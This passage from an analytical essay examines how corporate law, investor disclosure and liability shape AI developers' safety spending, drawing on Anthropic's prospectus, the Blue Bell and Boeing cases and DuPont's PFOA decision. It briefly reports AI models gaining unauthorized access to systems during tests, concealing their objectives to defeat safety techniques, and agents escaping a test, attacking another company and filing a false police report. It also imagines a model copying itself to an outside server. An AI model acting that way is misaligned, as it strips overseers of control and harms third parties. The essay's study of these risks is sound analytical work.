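A better argument for the enlightened standard is that directors may lack information. The economist Alex Edmans argued in a debate that effects on stakeholders are intangible and uncertain, so directors may underestimate them. Bebchuk and colleagues answer that the value of a brand is intangible too, and nobody thinks the law should remind directors about brands. But a company has a marketing department to speak up for its brand, and often has no one whose job is to represent people outside it. The risk of a rare AI disaster is also much harder to estimate than the value of a brand. If a board thinks the chance of an accident is 4% when it is really 10%, a duty that led it to commission an independent estimate could change its decision. However, Section 172 only requires directors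 to have regard to the community, and a board can do that while still relying on its mistaken estimate.

Some also hope that the enlightened standard will protect directors who privately want to do more for other people than shareholders would like. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that directors already have this protection, because courts rarely question a claim that spending will eventually pay off. They accept that the standard might also make investors more deferential, but see no reason to expect most executives to use the extra freedom to benefit others. Some founders of AI companies may be exceptions.

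Their most serious warning is that voters may demand less regulation if they come to believe that directors now look after everyone. When lobbying against a testing law, an AI developer could point to its directors' statutory duty to consider the community, and end up with less reason to be careful than before. This is a prediction, not a finding, but anyone who supports the enlightened standard for the sake of outsiders should take it seriously.

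### American boards may spend, but need not

American courts give directors similar freedom through the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest made a legitimate decision, and will not replace it with their own. The rule allowed the Chicago Cubs' directors to refuse to install lights without proving that the refusal was profitable.

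A board that wants to spend $100 million on safety therefore needs only a plausible account of how the spending could help shareholders in the long run, not proof that it will earn back its cost. But the directors should avoid announcing that it won't do so. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose controlling shareholders had defended it as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture rather than to make shareholders richer.

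The business judgment rule equally protects directors who refuse to spend on safety. If they read the safety team's proposal, ask sensible questions and decide that the money would do more good in sales, a shareholder who thinks they underestimated the danger has no case. So the rule removes a legal obstacle to safety spending but gives directors no reason to spend.

### The oversight duty

A board has less protection when it never looks at a risk. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to set up and heed a system for monitoring the company's central risks. Lawyers often call this oversight duty the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Prosecutors had accused the company of paying doctors to refer patients, and it paid about $250 million.

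Directors can breach the duty by making no real effort to set up such a system, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its warnings. Shareholders must prove bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Siebecker notes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI* that successful claims are rare.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued. Board records showed no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to the board. Managers had received worrying test results and inspection reports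 for years, but these had not reached the directors.

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed them on general operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical," and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. The court let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

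Two years later a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Crashes of its 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019 had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash the directors treated the matter largely as a public-relations problem. The court let the claim against the directors go ahead, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

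Delaware directors also may not break the law for profit. Suppose a statute requires a test that costs $50 million, and the expected fine for skipping it is $5 million. Under Jensen's dollar rule, applied literally, the company should skip the test. A Delaware director who knowingly skipped it would breach the duty of loyalty, however much money the company made. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, after an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 workers, the court wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." This limits value maximization, but only where lawmakers have already required or forbidden something.

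### What a frontier developer's board would have to do

At a frontier developer, the equivalent of Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream is presumably a model that causes serious harm. A company that warns investors about that risk in its prospectus would struggle to argue in court that it was peripheral. Judging by Blue Bell and Boeing, the board should assign the risk to a committee, discuss it on a regular schedule, and require managers to pass on alarming test results rather than let them decide what directors need to know. If testers reported that a model had tried to copy itself to an outside server and the directors discussed only the press coverage, they would repeat the mistake shareholders alleged at Boeing.

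Most of this is cheap compared with training a model, since the money goes to reports, meetings and perhaps some independent experts. It might indirectly lead to larger spending, because directors who have received a written warning may be uncomfortable doing nothing. But the duty does not require them to fund the search for rare faults. If they study the proposal and honestly decide that $30 million is too much, they have made a business judgment, and a court will probably not overturn it.

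The duty is also weaker where safety is not a matter of legal compliance. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into customers' systems. The shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith, or alleged that the company broke any law by failing to prevent the attack. Food and aircraft have had detailed safety rules for decades, while many of the precautions a frontier AI developer might take are still voluntary. A law making some of them compulsory would strengthen the directors' duties as well as the company's.

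Siebecker proposes extending the duty so that directors of large companies would sometimes have to show that they used the analytical tools reasonably available to them, or had a sound reason not to. Directors who made a serious effort would be protected from liability. AI systems could flag problems that managers had played down. Under such a standard, a frontier developer's board could hardly defend relying on a quarterly slide presentation if the company sold software that could search every test report for signs of danger. Courts have not adopted the proposal.

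### Whose losses count

The deaths in the Boeing crashes were central to the shareholders' lawsuit, but the $237.5 million settlement went to Boeing. The shareholders complained that the directors had let the company suffer a huge loss, and the settlement repaid a small part of it. Victims' families who wanted compensation had to bring their own claims against Boeing.

This is because Delaware directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A court held in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that these duties do not extend even to the shareholders' other investments. An outsider whom the company injures has an even weaker claim to the directors' loyalty. Even in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public's interests, members of the public cannot enforce any duty against the directors.

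The oversight duty can add to the pressure that a developer's own liability creates, but it does very little for victims whose losses the developer never has to pay. Suppose a developer's board ignores repeated warnings, and criminals then use its AI model to steal $500 million from people who never find out that the model was involved. If the developer broke no law, paid no compensation and lost no customers, its shareholders have no loss to recover from the directors. If the victims could trace the theft and make the developer pay, shareholders might try to recover the $500 million from the directors.

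## What do AI companies tell investors about safety?

Directors seldom have to justify a safety budget in court, but a company selling shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic did so in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, less than a month before its shares began trading. Investors can sue over false statements or serious omissions in a prospectus, so the wording reflects what the company's lawyers were prepared to defend as well as what its managers believe.

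### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay notes that it also courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

The same prospectus describes ways that safety could lose Anthropic money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company tells investors that it may delay, restrict or never release a model if tests show that the model needs more work, and that such decisions could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also concedes that its need to have the best models could conflict with its safety practices.

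Contracts for computing power make it more expensive to delay a model's release. Mills puts Anthropic's commitments at $750 billion, and some of the agreements require minimum payments even if customers buy less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If holding back a model for three months cost Anthropic 5% of that, it would lose $840 million in sales and still have to pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could easily survive the loss, and the decision to delay would depend on whether the people in charge would accept it.

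*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) examines who decides whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is creating similar risks anyway. Sharma calls these safeguards substantive, but wants boards to ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before every launch, so that a pause would not cause a financial crisis. That seems sensible, because the chief executive who judges whether a model is safe enough is also accountable for missed revenue.

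### What could go wrong

Anthropic's gravest warning is that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, which appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic does not say in that sentence whether it shares these concerns or how likely it thinks the outcome is.

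Some other disclosures describe past incidents. According to Mills, four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

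Anthropic also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. Its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. This is a problem for the business case because a company has to estimate how far a safety programme reduces its risk, and less reliable tests would make that estimate less reliable.

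A catastrophic incident might also be too large to insure. Anthropic warns that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover the harm. Shareholders and victims therefore can't assume that insurance would cover their losses.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus describes threats to the company's own reputation, business and finances. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, the deaths would be relevant to this section because of the damage to Anthropic. Chakravorti objects that the section leaves out harm to everyone else, but that objection applies at least as much to securities law as to Anthropic, since a risk section is meant to inform people who are thinking of buying shares.

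### Candid compared with what?

Mills counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Ortutay reports that the section takes up 93 of 335 pages, while that of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, takes up 38 of more than 250. Length is weak evidence of either honesty or concern. A company that has warned of a risk is harder to sue for hiding it, and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words even though no one expects its products to cause human extinction.

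Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, points out that Google and Microsoft regularly update the public on their efforts to develop AI responsibly. They also have large businesses besides AI, so an accident with one of their models would threaten a smaller part of what their shareholders own. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares when Anthropic did.

Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who read it closely, thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The two judgements are compatible, because Mills is comparing the document with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what he thinks the danger is. The prospectus does describe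 the danger in milder terms than Anthropic's chief executive, who estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

Mowshowitz's second complaint matters more for safety spending. If Anthropic expected to give up large profits for the public's sake, its lawyers would have good reason to tell buyers so plainly. Soft language is therefore some evidence that the company does not expect to sacrifice much, though not strong evidence, since managers about to sell shares also have a reason to reassure people.

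### Slowing down alone

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Anthropic's prospectus is less ambitious. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let independent evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of the plan only if the industry does so together. In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it must use AI to build better AI or lose to its competitors.

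A company that followed Jensen's dollar rule could easily end up with the same policy. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose some customers to rivals and its shareholders would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to other people. If everyone slowed down, Anthropic would get more safety and lose far fewer sales. Managers who care only about shareholders would therefore likely take Anthropic's position, but managers who care about the public might also take it if they think a lone slowdown achieves nothing.

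On the day the shares were listed, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. He told CNBC that AI now speeds up AI development so much that a company used to driving at 60 miles an hour could go at 200, and that Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90. Driving at 90 is consistent with the prospectus if "pacing" means holding each model back until it has been tested. But 90 is still 50% faster than 60, and the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

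### Spending figures

Taken literally, Amodei's comparison would mean that Anthropic gives up almost four-fifths of the extra speed AI has made possible and uses the surplus to build models "in the right way". That would be a very large safety budget, but the comparison is an analogy from an interview and nobody can audit it.

Headline financial figures such as revenue, cash and computing commitments don't show safety spending separately. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good. That stake was worth roughly $88 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading, but giving shares to a fund does not make a model safer before its release.

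An official safety budget would be hard to interpret because each AI developer can choose its own definition of safety spending. American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it goes to AI safety. One developer might count all its alignment research and another only its tests for dangerous abilities, and both might leave out sales lost by delaying a release.

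### What the share price cannot show

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, more than any previous first sale of shares. The price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. (Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports a lower total for a similar closing price. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13 billion, so they evidently rest on different share counts.)

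Anthropic's high share price doesn't show that the market has rewarded its well-known caution, because the price reflects everything investors expect from the company. The safety programme in the earlier example, which gained shareholders $60 million, would be worth about a third of a cent per Anthropic share, and the whole $2 billion accident would cost about 11 cents per share. By comparison, the price fell by almost $18 from its highest point to the close on the first day of trading. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) explains that people hold "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company will be.

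A much larger effect could be just as hard to see, because safety can both raise and lower the price. It may win customers and prevent lawsuits, but it may also delay models, and directors with a public mission may turn down profitable business. An investor could pay $97 because she thinks Anthropic's caution is good for sales, or because she expects the company to abandon it as soon as it becomes expensive. Separating these effects would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had the same models and staff but a smaller safety budget.

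Professional analysts have the same trouble. In research on how to price the company before it filed, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from one computing supplier would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. It gave governance, which includes the duty to balance mission and returns, a score of 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard.

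### Who can put the mission ahead of profit?

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh other interests alongside theirs. OpenAI has the same legal form. Few listed companies are public benefit corporations, and those that are, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

The duty allows directors to accept less profit for the sake of the public benefit, but sets no rule for how much less. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 to illustrate what the duty allows. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. Sarah Kreps, who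 directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Anthropic has therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in its performance through the special share they vote. Ortutay describes how the seven board seats divide:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
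| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent |

The trust can thus choose three directors freely but needs the founders' cooperation to choose a majority. Gadinis adds that it cannot make the company's everyday decisions. Sharma notes that if the trustees fail to act, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. That is a huge stake at a company of this size, and its owner would probably not sue to make the company less profitable.

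### Drift or overreach?

Critics disagree about how this arrangement is likely to fail. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that the pursuit of profit will gradually prevail. The term "amoral drift" comes from Hart and Zingales, who used it to discuss takeovers. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company and plans to make it less responsible. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay as it is, but knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, and so accepts the offer. Boards that expect such a bid pursue the profits themselves before a bidder can.

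The founders' votes make a hostile takeover of Anthropic very difficult. The law review chapter argues that the pressure will instead come from "superstakeholders", such as employees paid in shares and technology companies that supply computing power. These groups gain from higher profits and are hard to replace. Anthropic's business partners hold mostly non-voting shares, but a partner that can withdraw computing power can influence the company without a vote. PitchBook described a contract between Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, that either side could end with 90 days' notice.

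In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter accept that people charged with protecting a company's mission may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would end sales by the Israeli licensee. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, and Unilever lost billions in market value. A year later Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

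Both sides use OpenAI as evidence. Its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted for the firing left. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may well have made OpenAI less safe, because several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. The chapter blames the financial interests of the employees and Microsoft for defeating a board that was trying to do its job. The facts fit either account, but they do show that a board's legal power to stop a company is of little use if the staff can leave.

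Fried and Reiter's evidence for overreach is thin. It comes from two companies, and the dispute at one of them was about where to sell ice cream. The remedy they praise is Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders abolish the trust and remove the directors it appointed. This reassures investors because it limits how much the trust can cost them, but that limit also leaves the company more exposed to amoral drift. OpenAI has nothing similar, and its directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security matters.

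Fried and Reiter wrote before the prospectus appeared. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so much depends on what the founders want. They may care more about safety than most investors do, and they have made a voluntary pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. But Dario and Daniela Amodei were each worth almost $23 billion after the first day of trading, according to Huamani, and many employees own shares too. A delay that cost shareholders $1 billion would reduce the company's value by less than 0.1%, and few people would abolish the trust over that. If the trust's directors withheld a model and the company lost $500 billion in value, founders, employees and investors would all have a strong financial reason to remove them.

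## How much safety does the threat of lawsuits pay for?

Jensen left the law to deal with harm to third parties, and a developer that expects to pay damages to strangers has a financial reason to protect them. How much it spends on this depends partly on the legal rule, but mostly on how much of the harm it ends up paying for.

### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. California applies this kind of rule to electric utilities such as PG&E. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. In theory, both rules can lead companies to take the right amount of care.

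Take the search for rare faults from the earlier example, which costs $30 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. Suppose that the accident would do $4 billion of harm to outsiders. Under strict liability, the developer tries to minimize

$$s + P(s) \times H$$

where *s* is its spending on precautions, *P*(*s*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* is the harm. It keeps spending until a further dollar would save less than a dollar of expected harm, which is also where society would want it to stop. The search reduces expected damages from $120 million to $80 million, so the developer comes out $10 million ahead.

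Under negligence, the court makes a similar comparison after the accident. If a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented, a company that left it out was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo, and the court found a breach of duty. An AI developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals skip the same test. If an accident happens, the developer owes nothing if it ran the search, but may owe $4 billion if it didn't.

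Once the developer has met the standard, outsiders bear the remaining $80 million of expected harm under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability. Under negligence, the developer therefore has no reason to invent a precaution that no court would have thought to demand, or to ask whether it should release this kind of model at all. Strict liability gives it reason to do both, which matters because many of the best AI safety precautions may not exist yet. Judges also don't have to work out which tests a developer should have run.

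American product liability is strict in name, but victims usually have to prove that the product was defective. When they claim the defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which brings back much of the negligence test.

### What shrinks the bill

Both rules assume that the company pays for all the harm it is responsible for, and pays at once. A more realistic measure of the deterrent is

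$$\frac{p \times D}{(1+r)^t}$$

where *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay, *D* is the damages, *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until payment. Suppose that the victims have a 50% chance of winning, recover half their losses, and wait ten years, with a discount rate of 10%. The $40 million of harm that the search prevents then counts for only $3.9 million in the developer's budget.

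Negligence gives developers a weaker incentive than it first appears to, because victims normally have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury. Without that requirement, a developer that skipped the search would face $120 million in expected damages instead of none, and the search would pay for itself even if victims won just over a quarter of the time. But the search would have prevented only one accident in three, so the expected damages for skipping it are $40 million, and victims would have to win more than three-quarters of the time for the search to pay for itself.

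Many victims never reach court because they don't know that an AI model was involved. When they do know, the model's autonomy can make it hard to say who caused the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user's request was lawful, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. A California law that took effect in 2026 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove causation.

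Developers also deny that they had a duty to prevent harm by a user. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, *p* is zero for harm of this kind, however good the evidence.

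Settlements get money to victims sooner but can keep later victims from learning about the danger. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) describes chemical companies that offered larger sums to victims who signed strict confidentiality terms. The victim and her lawyer gain from accepting, but the people who might have learned from her case have no say in the agreement.

### The suits against AI developers

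Many of the injury suits concern people who used a chatbot while in distress. In August 2025, the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that the company blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If a jury accepts this, it will be strong evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI would already have had the precaution and used it only where copyright owners might sue.

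In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The teenager's father, Matthew Raine, opposed the move. The Superior Court of California (2026) put the cases on hold until a trial judge could take over. More families have sued since. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, filed three further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. Another couple allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

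In January 2026, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google agreed to settle several suits brought by other families, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. They did not disclose the terms, so other developers can learn little from the agreement about what such a death would cost them.

Third parties are suing too, and their cases are a better test of whether liability can push companies to spend on safety when customers cannot. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with cases in state court and did not address whether OpenAI was at fault. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the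 chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to murder him.

The largest group of third-party claims comes from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a shooter attacked a school on 10 February 2026. Families of the dead and injured allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities. The first seven suits accuse the company of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective product (Michigan Public, 2026).

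State governments are also suing OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is false advertising, because OpenAI allegedly said its products were safe when they were not. A state can usually win such a case without proving that the product caused any particular injury. But a developer can reduce its exposure to this charge by promising less, without making anything safer. The complaints cite, for instance, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

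In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order rather than damages, which makes sense because it would be hard to justify large damages for any of these incidents. An order restricting how developers test or release agents could cost them far more.

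Lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025 the US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The same year Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would lower *p* by protecting developers from some suits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers published certain information about their models. The European Commission had proposed a directive that would have raised *p* directly by letting courts presume causation in some AI cases, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the plan in early 2025.

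### DuPont's choice in 1984

AI litigation is too recent to show how a company weighs damages it expects to pay far in the future. DuPont, the chemical company, offers a much longer record. Shapira and Zingales read thousands of its internal documents, disclosed in lawsuits, to reconstruct a single decision.

From 1951 to 2013, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released PFOA, or C8, a chemical it used to make Teflon, into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in the human body. In 1981, after a rat study suggested a risk of birth defects, DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not warn the public.

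In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding communities, and the company found PFOA in it. The heads of nine business units met that May to consider three options. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives decided to continue without any measures to reduce the pollution, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984 dollars:

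| Option | Cost to DuPont | Harm to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profit | No harm from new emissions |
| Continue, and burn the waste | About $19 million | Much lower |
| Continue as before | About $100 million in legal sanctions, if caught | At least $369 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed and leaves out environmental damage. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have prevented harm worth far more than it cost, so building it would clearly have been better for society.

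DuPont's shareholders had less reason to want it. The company eventually paid over $1.1 billion, including $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 injury claims. The rest was mostly the cost of a class action settled in the mid-2000s. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984, and arrived at about $100 million. If *π* is the probability that DuPont would be caught and made to pay, the incinerator was worth building for shareholders only if

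$$\pi \times \$100\text{ million} > \$19\text{ million}$$

Polluting paid if the probability of punishment was below 19%. Stopping production would not have paid at any probability, because even certain punishment would have cost only a tenth of the profit lost by stopping.

To judge whether the chance of getting caught was below 19%, Shapira and Zingales point to four strokes of luck that helped the victims. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew how to find one obscure chemical among tens of thousands of documents. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia had just begun to let people who had not yet fallen ill sue for the cost of medical monitoring. And Bilott's team used $70 million from a settlement to pay residents to take blood tests and give interviews, which produced a study of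 65,000 people that linked PFOA to disease. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This overstates the point, because it gives only the chance of catching DuPont in this particular way. Another lawyer or a government laboratory might have discovered the pollution. Shapira and Zingales have better evidence that enforcement is weak in general. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

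The study also can't show that anyone at the meeting did this calculation. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people, and they don't know what odds the executives had in mind. They can largely rule out ignorance of the legal danger, since people inside the company called PFOA its "number one legal issue". They do establish that a well-informed board concerned only with shareholders could reasonably have made the same choice.

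Delay was the main reason the eventual damages posed so little threat to DuPont in 1984. If the company had expected to pay ten years sooner, the same sanctions would have had a present value of $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4%. The high interest rates of the 1980s also reduced the present value of the payments, which would have been roughly $390 million at a discount rate of 4%. Delay protected individuals even more than the company. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired.

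### Should a developer write things down?

DuPont caused some of that delay itself. One of its lawyers held workshops on how to avoid creating a paper trail about PFOA. The company numbered the copies of a 1994 memo so it could collect and shred them. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Kierans and colleagues advise AI developers to keep thorough records of their safety work. They argue that these records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure, because a court needs evidence of what the developer did to compare it with what a reasonable company would have done. Voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, can therefore matter in court. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good documentation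 can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. Mukherjee and Chang similarly want courts to treat the safeguards built into an AI system as evidence of how much care its makers took.

The Tumbler Ridge suits show why a company lawyer might hesitate to support funding a safety team. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the later complaints allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities and that public relations officials overruled it. OpenAI disputes this version of events. If the allegation is true, the safety team did its job, and its advice is now the most damaging evidence against the company. A developer without a safety team would not have created that evidence. The attorneys general likewise quote OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its agents escaped a test and attacked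 another company, Hugging Face.

Each argument is right about a different kind of company. A record that a developer found and fixed a fault helps it in court, but a record that it found a fault and released the model anyway can be ruinous. Keeping records therefore benefits a developer that expects to act on what it learns, while one that expects to release the model whatever the tests find has a reason not to run them. Shapira and Zingales warn that larger punitive damages could make this worse because they increase the reward for hiding what the company knows.

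Courts can make ignorance less attractive. The judge in the DuPont litigation had a scientist's deleted files recovered, and ruled that the jury should assume the worst about documents that the company's leading PFOA toxicologist had destroyed. Delaware courts have also begun to treat missing records as evidence against directors who face claims under the oversight duty. (In 2025, however, the state's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company documents, which makes such gaps harder to find.)

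### How far DuPont's calculation applies to AI

Lawsuits have followed harm much faster in the chatbot cases than they did for DuPont. The first Tumbler Ridge families sued 11 weeks after the shooting, whereas DuPont's neighbours did not learn for decades what was in their water. A chatbot also leaves a transcript, and people drinking tap water in West Virginia had no comparable record. Mathias Habib's father, for example, could count how often the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared in his son's conversations with ChatGPT.

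People who never used the product are more like DuPont's neighbours. The victim of a fraud or a cyberattack doesn't have the transcript, and the developer may not know what happened either. The nonprofits say in their complaint that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July 2026. Discovering a problem in days rather than decades is a great improvement, but only if the developer then tells the people affected. Like DuPont, the developer holds most of the evidence and decides which further tests to pay for.

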